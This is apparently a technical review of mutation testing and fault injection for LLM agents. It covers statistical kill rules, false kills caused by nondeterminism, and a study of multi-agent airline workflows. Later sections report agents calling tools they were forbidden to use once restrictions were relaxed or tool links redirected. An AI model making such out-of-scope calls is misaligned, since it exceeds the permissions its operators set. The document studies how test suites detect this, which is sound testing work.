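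*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes a study that reviewed 1,024 papers and collected 191 such relations for language tasks. The researchers tested 36 of them on three models in about 560,000 tests, and the models violated the relations 18% of the time on average. The full study, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), reports failure rates from 0% to 80% for individual relations.

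Two of AgentAssay's mutation operators, reordering the tools and reordering the context, also appear in its list of metamorphic relations. If tests detect a difference after the tools are reordered, that raises the mutation score, but under the metamorphic relation the same difference is a fault in the agent. For most agents the second interpretation makes more sense, because the order of the tools shouldn't affect whether a customer gets a refund.

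Researchers have so far changed agents' memory mainly to evaluate the agents themselves. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) alters users' questions and the information an agent has stored from earlier conversations, looking for cases where the agent uses its memory badly. The same changes could be used to evaluate a test suite, by checking whether its tests fail when a stored fact is missing or out of date.

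### Making tools fail during a run

Run-time fault injection leaves the agent's configuration unchanged. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records a normal run, then replays it with only one tool response changed. If the agent then makes different tool calls, those calls go to the real tools. The developer can add a fix, such as an automatic retry, and repeat the run with the same fault.

Mazumder and Lia tested five agents on 120 scenarios. The agents passed 92% of the scenarios with faults such as timeouts and denied permissions, but only 47.5% of those where a tool returned stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. When a tool gave India's population from the 2011 census, three of the five agents presented it as the current figure. For the weakest agent, automatic retries raised the number of timeout scenarios it passed from 3 out of 10 to all 10, but hardly helped with stale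 data. Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves, so they treat the difference between the two kinds of fault as a hypothesis.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) injects faults into tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. A program between the agent and the tool can alter a few characters or words, return an error or the wrong type of data, delay the response, or never respond. The faults reduced the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and a model with six times as many parameters as another kept no larger share of its normal score.

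No fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs with fault injection switched on, in some cases because the agent never called a tool. These runs resemble tests that never reach a mutated line of code. Excluding them changes the drop in the average score from 60% to 67%.

A failing tool can also be used to judge tests, as muteval does. Suppose the refund tool denies access and the agent handles the fault well by telling the customer that it couldn't send the money. A test that expects a completed refund fails, which kills the mutant. The mutant survives if the test checks only for a polite reply, because that test still passes.

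### Which changes should the operators imitate?

AgentAssay recommends that mutation operators range from subtle to severe, change one component at a time, imitate changes that happen in practice, and can be combined. Changing one component makes a kill easier to explain. Imitating real changes requires evidence about what goes wrong, and most of the operators above lack it.

Iannillo and colleagues based their mix of faults on 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes in public MCP projects, about 14,800 of which described a failure. Explicit errors make up 71% of the mix, and 91% of the faults are permanent, meaning they recur until someone fixes the cause. The researchers warn that public bug reports overrepresent persistent problems, which are easier to reproduce, so the mix is better for a stress test than for estimating how often tools fail in use.

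In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how tools changed across 9,273 versions of 515 MCP servers, the programs that provide the tools. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%. In the published packages, the most common changes were rewritten tool descriptions and new tools.

From these histories, they derived 11 operators that change tools, their parameters or their descriptions. When they evaluated agents with these operators, GPT-5.4's task completion score fell by 13.7% on the changed servers. Adding or modifying tools lowered performance the most, while removing redundant ones had almost no effect. An operator that removes tools at random may therefore produce many harmless mutants. AgentAssay has no operator for adding a tool.

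The next table compares the two broader catalogues with changes that could affect the refund agent.

| Real change | AgentAssay | muteval |
|---|---|---|
| A developer deletes an instruction | Yes | Yes |
| A developer types the wrong refund limit | No | Yes |
| A tool's description changes | Yes, by adding misleading text | No |
| A new tool becomes available | No | No |
| A tool returns wrong data | No | Yes |
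| A developer changes a handoff | No | No |
| The team switches to another model | Yes | Only to a weaker one |
| The provider updates the model without notice | Only roughly | Only roughly |

The last change is hard to imitate because the team doesn't know what the provider will alter. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers can update a model's weights, safety policies or serving infrastructure without changing its web address.

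*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a way to detect such updates from the probabilities a model assigns to a single token. The researchers checked 189 model services every hour for more than four months. They report 37 likely changes in about 43 years of combined tracking, or nearly one per service per year. The rate varied between companies, and the researchers detected no changes in OpenAI's 19 services. Some of the changes may have been too small to affect an agent's decisions.

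Replacing the whole model crudely imitates an update that only makes the model refuse more requests or format tool calls differently. If a provider offers two dated versions of the same model, a tester can imitate such an update more closely by using one as the original and the other as the mutant. Even tests that detect the difference will miss a silent update if nobody reruns them after the agent's release.

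## When is a mutant killed if the original also varies?

In ordinary mutation testing, a test kills a mutant if it gives a different result on the mutant than on the original program. This rule fails for an LLM agent because two runs of the same agent can differ with no fault injected, so a test can "kill" an exact copy of the original.

To tell a fault from ordinary variation, the tester has to run both versions many times and compare how often each one succeeds. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80% takes about 215 runs of each version per test, so testing 40 mutants with 20 tests takes about 172,000 mutant runs. Some methods reduce this number, but other shortcuts reintroduce false kills or hide mutants that the tests missed.

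### How a test kills an identical copy

Suppose the refund agent usually looks up the order and then refuses the refund, but its trace differs in 20% of runs, perhaps because it asks a question first. Suppose also that the "mutant" is an identical copy of the agent. If a tester runs the copy once per test and counts any departure from the usual trace as a kill, each test has a 20% chance of killing it. With ten independent tests, the chance that at least one kills it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

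A majority vote helps. In their workflow study, Kahani and Bagherzadeh run each mutant three times per test and count a kill if at least two runs differ from the original's usual behaviour. For the identical copy, there are two ways this can happen:

- Exactly two runs depart from the usual trace. There are three ways to choose the two runs, so the probability is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096.
- All three runs depart from it, with probability 0.2³ = 0.008.

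One test therefore kills the copy with probability 0.104. The copy survives all ten tests with probability 0.896¹⁰ ≈ 0.33, so at least one test kills it about two thirds of the time. The next table shows these probabilities for larger votes.

| Rule for one test | False kill by one test | By at least one of ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run out of 1 differs | 20% | 89% |
| At least 2 out of 3 | 10.4% | 67% |
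| At least 3 out of 5 | 5.8% | 45% |
| At least 5 out of 9 | 2.0% | 18% |

False kills can make a mediocre test suite look good. If ten such tests can detect half of the mutants, and the other half behave just like the original on those tests, the two-out-of-three rule raises the mutation score from 50% to about 83%.

More runs help only if the usual trace occurs more than half the time. If an agent produces its usual trace in only 35% of runs, a single test under the two-out-of-three rule kills an identical copy 72% of the time, and voting over more runs raises that rate. Comparing something less detailed than the whole trace, such as which tools the agent called, reduces the problem.

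A tester can save money by reusing the original's runs for every mutant, but a mistake in these runs affects all the results. If the agent in the first example has only one alternative trace, there is a 10.4% chance that this trace appears in at least two of the original's three runs and becomes the baseline. The test would then kill almost 90% of identical copies of the original.

### Flaky tests in ordinary software

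Ordinary mutation testing has a milder version of this problem. A *flaky test* can pass in one run and fail in the next, although the code is the same. Shi, Bell and Marinov (2019), in *Mitigating the Effects of Flaky Tests on Mutation Testing*, found that even tests that always pass can cause problems, because the statements they reach can vary between runs. They ran the tests of 30 Java projects 17 times without a failure, but for 22% of the statements, at least one test reached the statement in some runs and not in others.

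One project has a loop that waits for a task to finish. If the task finishes early, the test never enters the loop. Nine tests could reach this code, but only four reached it in every one of ten runs. Whether a mutant inside the loop is killed might therefore depend on timing.

Shi and colleagues changed a mutation tool to record whether each test had reached the altered code. If a test hadn't, its result was "unknown", even if it failed. This left 2,866 of 66,518 mutants unknown. The mutation score was 77.7% if all the unknown mutants counted as survivors and 82.0% if they all counted as killed. Rerunning the tests and isolating them from one another reduced the number of unknown mutants by 79.4%.

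For some agent mutants, checking whether a run reached the mutated component can rule out false kills. If a mutation makes a refund tool return an error, a run that never calls the tool can't reveal the fault, so a difference in that run is not a real kill. The check doesn't work for prompt mutants, because the model receives the altered prompt in every run and the trace doesn't record whether the alteration influenced the model's output.

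*FlakiMe* (2019) made tests fail at random with a controlled probability and found that this raised mutation scores only modestly. The increase can't exceed the number of surviving mutants that flaky tests cover, and it was larger in projects with low scores. This result is less reassuring for agents because almost any test that calls a live model can vary.

A mutation can also make a stable test flaky. *Test Flimsiness* (Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues, 2026) found this in 15 of 28 Python projects. In one project, a mutated sorting function treated some different names as equal, so their order depended on the order the computer read the files in. A test for alphabetical order then failed only sometimes. Agent mutants can easily behave like this, because deleting an instruction may make a mistake more likely but not certain.

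### Three verdicts and three kinds of kill

*AgentAssay* gives each version of an agent a verdict on each test scenario. The tester chooses a minimum pass rate θ, runs the agent n times and calculates the share of runs that pass, p̂. The *Wilson interval* then gives a range of plausible values for the true pass rate:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The version passes if the lower end is at least θ and fails if the upper end is below θ. Otherwise the verdict is *inconclusive*, which means that the tester needs more runs. The table uses a minimum of 85%.

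| Successful runs | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 78.6% to 95.7% | Inconclusive |
| 90 of 100 | 82.6% to 94.5% | Inconclusive |
| 180 of 200 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |
| 70 of 100 | 60.4% to 78.1% | Fail |

A test suite kills a mutant if at least one of these conditions holds for some scenario:

1. The mutant and the original get different verdicts.
2. Their pass rates differ by at least a chosen minimum, and the difference is statistically significant.
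3. The distribution of their outputs, or of some feature of their traces, differs significantly.

Taken literally, the first condition allows many false kills. An agent with 180 successes in 200 runs passes, but one with 179 gets an inconclusive verdict. Two identical agents with a true pass rate of 90% therefore get different verdicts about half the time. A remark in *AgentAssay* mentions only changes between pass and fail, and limiting the condition to those would avoid most of these false kills.

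The second condition is more reliable because it compares the two versions directly. If the original passes 45 of 50 runs and the mutant passes 40, a standard two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.16, so the mutant survives. If they pass 180 and 160 of 200 runs, the pass rates are still 90% and 80%, but the p-value is about 0.005, so the tests kill the mutant if the required minimum difference is ten points or less.

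The minimum should still be smaller than the drop in pass rate the team wants to detect. If a mutant's true pass rate is exactly ten points lower, the measured difference will be less than ten points about half the time, so a ten-point minimum would miss about half of such mutants no matter how many runs the team added.

### How many runs does a kill need?

To compare an original pass rate p_b with a lower rate p_c, the one-sided formula in *AgentAssay* is

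n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² × [p_b(1 − p_b) + p_c(1 − p_c)] / (p_b − p_c)²

where n is the number of runs of each version, α is the false-alarm rate and 1 − β is the *power*, the chance of detecting a real fall of this size. With 5% false alarms and 90% power, the two z values are 1.645 and 1.282, and the square of their sum is about 8.56. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the result is 8.56 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 215 runs after rounding up.

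| Fall in pass rate | Runs of each version per test | Mutant runs for 40 mutants and 20 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | 746 | 596,800 |
| 90% to 80% | 215 | 172,000 |
| 90% to 70% | 65 | 52,000 |
| 90% to 50% | 19 | 15,200 |

The formula is an approximation and is less accurate for small numbers of runs. *AgentAssay* gives a cost of $5 to $15 a run for complex tasks on leading models, so 172,000 runs would cost between $860,000 and $2.58 million. Its own experiments used very short tasks and cost about 0.3 cents a run on average. At that rate, 172,000 runs would cost about $500.

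*AgentAssay* gives about 109 runs for a similar case, in which the tester compares one agent with a fixed standard of 90%. The formula it cites gives 190 instead. A standard one-sided formula for that case gives 102, but the tester can use it for a mutant only if they already know the original's pass rate.

Every mutant is compared with the same original, so running the original more often can reduce the total number of runs. With 1,000 runs of the original per test, each mutant needs 149 runs instead of 215. The total, including the original's runs, falls from 176,300 to 139,200.

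Studies that compare agents have also found that a few runs are not enough. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that single-run scores on a benchmark of real software issues varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which ran each pairing of an agent and a model three times, the weaker of two pairings came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws.

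*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a two-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent for 80% power and 15 for 95%. These numbers look much smaller than 215 because each run covers a whole benchmark. Nine runs of a 500-task benchmark are 4,500 attempts.

### Stopping early

A *sequential probability ratio test*, or SPRT, checks the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough. Suppose the tester wants to know whether a mutant still passes 90% of the time or only 80%, with the same error rates as before:

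1. The score starts at 0.
2. After each success, the tester adds ln(0.8/0.9), which is about −0.118. After each failure, the tester adds ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.693.
3. If the score reaches −2.25 or lower, the tester stops and accepts the 90% rate. If it reaches 2.89 or higher, the tester stops and accepts the 80% rate, which kills the mutant.
4. Otherwise, the tester runs the mutant again.

The limits, calculated from the error rates, are ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25 and ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89. One failure cancels out about six successes. The mutant survives after twenty successes in a row, and five failures in a row kill it.

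The test takes about 54 runs on average if the true rate is 90% or 80%, roughly half the 102 needed with a fixed number of runs. (*AgentAssay* gives 34 for the 80% case, but its formula also gives about 54.) If the true rate is near 85%, the test takes about 78 runs on average because the evidence doesn't clearly favour either rate.

In *AgentAssay*'s experiments, SPRT stopped after an average of 22 runs instead of 100. However, every agent passed every run, which is close to the quickest possible case, so the saving would be smaller for agents that sometimes fail.

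At 54 runs per comparison, the 40 mutants and 20 tests would need about 43,200 mutant runs. This assumes the tester knows the original's pass rate. If the tester thinks it is 90% but it is 80%, the sequential test will kill an identical copy of the original about 90% of the time. The original therefore still needs many runs before the sequential tests begin.

A tester can save more by stopping work on a mutant as soon as one test kills it. This happens sooner if the tester first runs the tests most likely to reveal the fault.

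### Many tests and a control

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to each comparison, so with 20 independent tests, an identical copy of the original has a 64% chance of at least one false kill (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). This is almost as bad as the two-out-of-three rule with ten tests.

The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Each of the 20 tests then needs a p-value below 0.0025, and detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes 418 runs of each test per version instead of 215. Running all 20 tests on the 40 mutants would take 334,400 runs.

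*AgentAssay* uses a less strict version, the *Holm–Bonferroni correction*, when it combines the results of a test suite. It compares the smallest p-value with α/m, where m is the number of tests, the next smallest with α/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. This makes it easier to find several affected tests, but the smallest p-value must still be at most 0.0025 to kill a mutant. *AgentAssay*'s definition of a kill includes neither correction.

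A team that only needs a mutation score can correct for the 20 tests on each mutant without correcting for all 800 comparisons. At most 5% of the equivalent mutants should then be killed by chance, which is two mutants if all 40 are equivalent. A developer who plans to investigate every kill may want a stricter limit.

Another option is to combine all the tests into one average pass rate, which leaves one comparison per mutant. But if a mutant's pass rate falls from 90% to zero on one of 20 tests and is unchanged on the rest, the average falls by only 4.5 points. For retrained neural networks, *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity* (2025) tests each input separately, so that adding inputs can't undo a kill.

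Whatever rule decides that a mutant is killed, the tester should also apply it to unchanged copies of the original. The share of copies killed estimates the false-kill rate. One surviving copy is weak evidence that the rate is low, and even if 20 independent copies all survive, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is 14%.

The control should run under the same conditions as the mutants. If a team runs the original on Monday and the mutants on Wednesday, a model update on Tuesday could look like a fault in every mutant. Parry and colleagues avoided this kind of error by mixing runs of the original and the mutants in random order. They ran each original test suite 12,000 times and examined over 30 million combinations of a mutant and a test. In 1,045 of these, the test never failed on the original but failed in some of the mutant's runs. After correction for the number of comparisons,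 709 remained significant.

### A survivor may not be equivalent

When a system's behavior varies, "equivalent" can be defined in more than one way. *Mutation Testing with Hyperproperties* (2019) treats a mutant as equivalent if it never does anything that the original couldn't do. In one example, the original drinks machine can produce tea and the mutant can't, but the mutant still counts as equivalent because the original could produce all of its outputs.

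This definition doesn't suit an LLM agent, because a model that samples words from its predicted probabilities can produce almost any reply. If the original sends an unapproved refund once in a million runs and the mutant does so in half of them, this definition doesn't distinguish them, because both can send the refund. The definition in *AgentAssay* correctly treats them as different, because it requires equivalent agents to have the same distribution of outputs.

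No finite number of runs can prove that two distributions are identical, so *AgentAssay* presumes that a mutant is equivalent if a set number of runs on a set number of scenarios reveals no significant difference, and removes it from the score. But with 50 runs of each version, a one-sided test detects a fall in pass rate from 90% to 80% only about 41% of the time. A mutant that fails twice as often as the original could therefore be removed as equivalent.

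*AgentAssay* acknowledges that this can inflate the score. Suppose a suite kills 20 of 40 mutants and only four of the survivors are truly equivalent. The correct score is 20/36, or 56%. If the rule also removes ten faulty survivors, the score rises to 20/26, or 77%. In the worst case, the tester uses the same scenarios, runs and significance rule to decide whether a mutant is killed and whether it is equivalent. Every survivor then counts as equivalent, and any suite that kills at least one mutant scores 100%.

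A better method is an *equivalence test*. The tester chooses a difference small enough to ignore, such as five percentage points, and accepts the mutant as equivalent for practical purposes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that limit. If both versions have a true pass rate of 90%, the test needs about 780 runs of each version for a 90% chance of accepting the mutant as equivalent. The result applies only to the scenario and measure the tester chose.

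Most teams won't have the resources to do this for every survivor. They can leave undecided mutants in the denominator and report how many there are. The score may then be too low, but running fewer tests can't raise it by making more mutants look equivalent.

### Noise from a judge

An LLM judge adds errors of its own. Suppose it accepts a good run with probability s and rejects a bad run with probability c. If the agent's true success rate is p, the measured rate is

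ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)

If the judge accepts 90% of good runs and rejects 90% of bad ones (s = c = 90%), true success rates of 90% and 80% are measured as 82% and 74%. The difference shrinks from ten points to eight, and the number of runs needed to detect it rises from 215 to 455. *AgentAssay* describes the measured rate as the agent's success rate multiplied by the judge's accuracy, which leaves out the bad runs that the judge accepts.

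Judging the same run several times doesn't provide more evidence about the agent, so ten judgements of one refund conversation still count as one run. If a harmless mutation makes replies shorter and the judge scores long ones higher, more runs will make a false kill more likely. Where possible, the test should use ordinary code to check facts, such as whether the agent sent the money.

### Comparing traces instead of pass rates

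A trace may reveal a fault in far fewer runs than a pass rate, which records only one yes-or-no result per run. Suppose the original looks up the order in 98% of runs, and deleting an instruction reduces this to 40%. By the same approximate formula, about seven runs of each version are enough to detect the change. The pass rate might barely change if most test orders qualify for a refund anyway.

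*AgentAssay* compares many features at once. It converts each trace into a *behavioural fingerprint* of 14 numbers, which describe such things as tool use, the number of steps, errors, the length of the reply and the cost. A test called Hotelling's T² then compares the average fingerprints:

T² = [n_b n_c / (n_b + n_c)] (f̄_b − f̄_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f̄_b − f̄_c)

Here n_b and n_c are the numbers of runs of the two versions, f̄_b and f̄_c are their average fingerprints, and S is the covariance matrix. Dividing by the covariance gives less weight to differences in features that normally vary a lot.

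*AgentAssay* reports that fingerprints had a detection power of 86%, while pass rates had none. But the experiment injected no faults and the agents passed every run, so the 86% doesn't measure how often fingerprints detect real faults. Some or all of the detections may have been false alarms. Experiments with injected faults were still in preparation.

A difference between traces also doesn't mean that the test suite would have caught the fault. If a mutant stops looking up orders but every assertion still passes, the test input reveals the change in the trace, but the assertions miss it. This resembles a weak kill in ordinary software, where the program's state changes but the output doesn't. In everyday use, the tests have to detect the fault through their own assertions. Teams should therefore report trace differences separately from failed tests, and choose which features to compare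 before looking at the results.

### Temperature zero and caching

A model's *temperature* controls how randomly it chooses each token. Repeated runs are still needed at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) points out that output can still vary with the way the server groups requests. Tools and web pages can also return different results.

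Even perfectly repeatable output wouldn't solve the problem. Replacing one word in a prompt with a synonym could change the most probable next token and lead the agent to take a different but equally good path. The mutant's output would then differ from the original's every time, even though the mutant has no fault. If customers use the agent at a higher temperature, tests at temperature zero may also miss mistakes that occur in only some runs.

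Caching can create the opposite problem. If a provider stores replies and returns them for identical requests, 50 runs may contain only one independent result. The original's prompts have been in use longer, so their replies are more likely to be stored, and the original may look more consistent than its mutants. *AgentAssay* recommends varying the temperature and random seed to avoid this, but changing the temperature also changes the agent. Turning off reply caching is safer where the provider allows it.

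Huo and colleagues note that current testing frameworks give only limited support for controlling, replaying or recording the random parts of a run. Mocking the model avoids most of this difficulty for mutants in the harness, so the ordinary kill rule works again. Mutants of the prompt or the model still need repeated live runs.

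## Which workflow faults do common test suites miss?

A workflow can contain a serious fault and still answer most customers correctly. If a developer accidentally lets the airline's FAQ agent change seats, customers who ask about baggage won't notice. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh injected faults like this into the ten workflows from their coverage study and used 29,601 live runs to find which faults different test suites would reveal.

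Suites modelled on common testing practice missed 28% to 51% of the faults that changed how the agents worked together, and 44% to 60% of those that let an agent make a forbidden tool call. The result for forbidden calls is fairly solid, but the result for how agents worked together is less certain because the experiment had no control for false kills and the comparison suite scores 100% by definition.

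### Fourteen ways to break a workflow

The mutation operators change a workflow's handoffs, tools, restrictions, agents or instructions, with one change per mutant. The table shows them applied to the airline workflow, in which a triage agent passes customers to an FAQ agent or a seat-booking agent.

| Family | Operator | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Handoffs | Remove | Triage can't hand off to the FAQ agent |
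| Handoffs | Redirect | The FAQ agent's handoff to triage goes to seat booking instead |
| Handoffs | Reverse | None, because every handoff already has a reverse |
| Handoffs | Add | The FAQ agent can hand off to seat booking |
| Tools | Remove | The FAQ agent loses its lookup tool |
| Tools | Redirect | The FAQ agent gets the seat tool in place of the lookup tool |
| Tools | Break | The lookup tool returns an error or malformed data |
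| Tools | Rename | The seat tool gets a similar name, such as `change_seat` |
| Restrictions | Relax | The FAQ agent gets permission to change seats |
| Restrictions | Tighten | The seat-booking agent loses permission to change seats |
| Restrictions | Remove | The ban on the FAQ agent changing seats disappears, but no permission replaces it |
| Agents and instructions | Remove an agent | The FAQ agent and its links disappear |
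| Agents and instructions | Swap instructions | None, because both specialists have the same instructions in the specification |
| Agents and instructions | Clear instructions | The FAQ agent's instructions disappear |

These operators produced 35 mutants of the airline workflow, three of which add a handoff. Only two handoffs between different agents were missing from the workflow, so at least one of the three added handoffs must be a duplicate or go from an agent to itself.

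The ten workflows had 1,873 mutants in total. To save money, Kahani and Bagherzadeh kept at most 50 per operator in each workflow, and at most 10 in the largest, Octagon. This left 1,084.

Broken tools and changed instructions don't alter the workflow graph, so comparing the graphs before and after the change would never reveal them. Running the tests exposed a change in coordination in 124 of the 174 mutants with these faults.

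### Three kinds of kill

A mutant counts as killed if at least two of its three runs on a test meet one of these criteria:

- **Coordination:** the agents call different tools, make different handoffs or trigger different blocked calls than the original usually does. The order doesn't matter.
- **Outcome:** the workflow completes a task it used to refuse, or the reverse, or the tool calls and handoffs happen in a different order.
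- **Forbidden call:** an agent successfully calls a tool that the original workflow forbids it to use.

Suppose a developer removes the handoff from triage to the FAQ agent, and a test sends a customer's question about the baggage allowance. In the original workflow, triage hands the conversation to the FAQ agent, which looks up the answer. In the mutant, triage replies that no FAQ agent is available. The test kills the mutant on coordination, because the handoff and the tool call are missing, and on outcome, because the workflow can no longer answer the question. A test with a seat request would miss the fault, because that request takes the same route in both versions.

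If the developer relaxes the restriction on the FAQ agent so that it may change seats, the baggage question still gets the same answer by the same route, and the mutant survives. To reveal the fault, a message has to reach the FAQ agent and lead it to change a seat, for example "What is the baggage allowance, and can you move me to 14C while you're at it?"

In the original, the harness blocks the call if the FAQ agent tries to change the seat. In the mutant the call succeeds, which meets all three criteria. But Kahani and Bagherzadeh note that the agent makes this call only some of the time, so even a test that targets the fault may miss it. The customer also gets the seat they asked for, so a test that checks only the booking would pass.

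The outcome criterion can detect some faults that leave coordination unchanged. For example, if the lookup tool returns an error, the FAQ agent may call it as usual and then tell the customer that it can't help. Of the airline's four broken-tool mutants, tests could kill two under the coordination criterion and three under the outcome criterion.

### What the suites missed

Each of the four test suites selects from the obligations in the coverage study: reach every agent, use every permitted tool, make every handoff and probe every forbidden tool. GPT-4.1 mini again wrote one customer message per obligation and ran the agents. An obligation has the same message in every suite that includes it, so the suites differ only in which obligations they include.

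The *developer-style* suite represents a developer's quick checks. It concentrates on agents within two handoffs of the entry agent and the tools those agents may use. The *task-success* suite has one test that reaches each agent and, for each agent with permitted tools, one test of a permitted tool. The *random* suite is a 10% sample of all obligations, and the *full structural* suite contains all of them.

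| Suite | Coordination | Outcome | Forbidden call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-style | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.559 |
| Task-success | 0.560 | 0.563 | 0.503 |
| Random | 0.488 | 0.506 | 0.401 |
| Full structural | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mutants in the denominator | 983 | 1,010 | 177 |

Adding the outcome criterion hardly changes the scores, because most faults that affect the outcome also affect which tools and agents take part. Forbidden calls are harder to detect. Only two operators can produce them. One relaxes a restriction (116 of the 177 mutants), and the other redirects a permitted tool link to a forbidden tool (61).

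The next table breaks down the outcome scores for seven of the fourteen operators.

| Fault | Developer-style | Task-success | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool removed | 1.000 | 0.855 | 0.710 |
| Restriction tightened | 0.968 | 0.651 | 0.619 |
| Handoff removed | 0.769 | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| Tool broken | 0.726 | 0.258 | 0.113 |
| Restriction relaxed | 0.616 | 0.568 | 0.488 |
| Instructions cleared | 0.378 | 0.324 | 0.270 |
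| Restriction removed | 0.280 | 0.200 | 0.190 |

An added permission is harder to notice than a lost one because ordinary tests ask agents to do their jobs. If the seat-booking agent loses permission to change seats, any test that asks for a new seat is likely to reveal the fault. But if the FAQ agent gains that permission, everything that worked before still works. The fault appears only when the FAQ agent changes a seat, and ordinary tests give it little reason to do that.

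Broken tools are a simpler problem. A test can catch a broken tool only by calling it, and the smaller suites often have no test that does. The task-success suite tests only one tool per agent, so it can easily miss a fault in another tool.

### A removed restriction may not be a fault

The developer-style and task-success suites did worst at detecting removed restrictions. Kahani and Bagherzadeh define this operator as deleting the ban on a tool without adding a permission, which leaves the tool uncallable. Consistent with that definition, none of the 126 mutants of this kind led to a successful forbidden call. The agent gained no new ability, so their explanation that the suites did badly because the agent seldom uses the ability it gains can't be right.

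It isn't clear what the tests detected instead. If an agent tries to use the tool, the original workflow records a blocked call and the mutant may not, which would count as a change in coordination. Other kills may be false. Mutants that relax restrictions are better evidence that added permissions are hard to notice, because they do let the agent use the tool.

Mutating access policies in ordinary software raises a similar ambiguity. *A Generic Metamodel For Security Policies Mutation* (Mouelhi, Fleurey and Baudry, 2008) defines operators that add, delete or alter rules in any rule-based policy language, and notes that the same operator can imitate very different flaws in different languages. One of its example policies, for a library, contains both permissions and prohibitions. Deleting the rule that lets students borrow books on working days could remove a permission. Deleting the rule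 that stops them borrowing on holidays might grant one or change nothing, depending on what the system does when no rule applies.

### Why the full suite can't lose

The full structural suite scores 1.000 by definition. Kahani and Bagherzadeh count a mutant as killable only if at least one relevant test from the full set of obligations kills it, and they exclude all other mutants from the denominator. They acknowledge this and use the suite as an upper reference point. The other suites' scores therefore measure the share of the full suite's kills that each also achieves, and faults that no test revealed don't count against any suite.

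This makes false kills particularly troublesome. Suppose every mutant were an identical copy of the original, with no fault to find, and each test had a 10.4% chance of killing it by accident, as in the earlier example of a two-out-of-three vote. With nine tests per mutant, roughly the average in this experiment, the full suite would kill 63% of the copies. The score's denominator would include only those copies, so the full suite would score 1.000. A smaller suite with four of the nine tests would score about 0.57.

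Many of the kills in the experiment must be real, because removing an agent or a tool clearly changes what a workflow can do, but the paper doesn't show how many are. Kahani and Bagherzadeh write that they report the rate of accidental kills, but they give no figure and describe no control in which the original workflow runs against itself. They also mention an audit of equivalent mutants without giving its results. The full and random suites ranked in the same order in a smaller pilot, but accidental kills would produce that order too, because a larger suite has more chances to kill a mutant by accident.

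The random suite's score is another reason for caution. With a tenth of the tests, it killed almost half as many coordination mutants as the full suite. For a 10% sample to do this, at least six of the roughly nine tests that Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran on each mutant would have to kill it, on average. That is plausible for a missing agent. It is less plausible for an unnecessary handoff, yet the random suite also caught half of those. Each workflow had only one random sample, so the result may be due to chance.

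Evidence about the model's consistency is somewhat reassuring. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks and compared the order of their tool calls. GPT-4.1 mini was the most consistent, averaging 1.6 different sequences per task. However, these were single agents with no handoffs, and models were less consistent on ambiguous requests. Many of the messages in the mutation study are deliberately tempting or lie on the border between two agents' jobs, so they may produce more variation.

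### Forbidden calls are better evidence

The forbidden-call criterion can never kill an identical copy of the original, because the harness blocks every forbidden call, so the main doubt about the other two criteria does not apply to it. At least one test triggered a forbidden call in each of 177 mutants. The task-success suite did so in 89 of them and missed the other 88, while the developer-style suite missed 78.

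Even if the task-success suite caught all 61 redirected tools, it must also have caught at least 28 of the 116 relaxed restrictions, and none of its tests were designed to tempt an agent. The scores therefore don't support the claim that agents seldom use a permission they shouldn't have.

This is more puzzling given the coverage study by Kahani and Bagherzadeh, which used the same model and workflows as the mutation study. Outside Octagon, the coverage study's probes led agents to attempt only 17 of 116 forbidden calls, but relaxing the same 116 restrictions in the mutation study led to a successful forbidden call in at least 106 cases.

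Kahani and Bagherzadeh don't explain the difference. Each mutant ran on several tests instead of one probe, which gave the agent more opportunities. The agents may also behave differently once the specification lists a tool as permitted. The mutation study's messages may have been more direct, because the coverage study rejected any message that named the tool or the agent, and the mutation study describes no such check. The two rates are so far apart that neither is a good estimate of how often an agent would misuse a permission in practice.

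The random suite's low score probably has more to do with its size than with a lack of forbidden-tool probes. Kahani and Bagherzadeh say that only the full structural suite includes these probes, but the random suite draws from all 403 obligations, and 248 of those are probes of forbidden tools. About six in ten of its tests should therefore be probes.

### How close are these suites to real ones?

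The suites differ greatly in size. For the airline, the full structural suite has 13 tests, the task-success suite has five and the random suite has about one. Larger suites usually find more faults, so the experiment can't show whether choosing tests by structure finds more faults than choosing the same number another way. A fairer comparison would give every suite the same number of tests and repeat the random selection many times.

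The three smaller suites are also stand-ins for developers' own tests. Kahani and Bagherzadeh built them from simple selection rules. A real airline team might have few tests but include one for unauthorised seat changes, because that mistake would be costly.

In another respect, the stand-ins are probably better than real suites at detecting faults. They have no assertions of their own, and the experiment instead counts any relevant difference between a mutant's trace and the original's. The score of 0.503 therefore measures how often the test messages triggered a forbidden call. A team would need a separate check on the trace to detect such a call.

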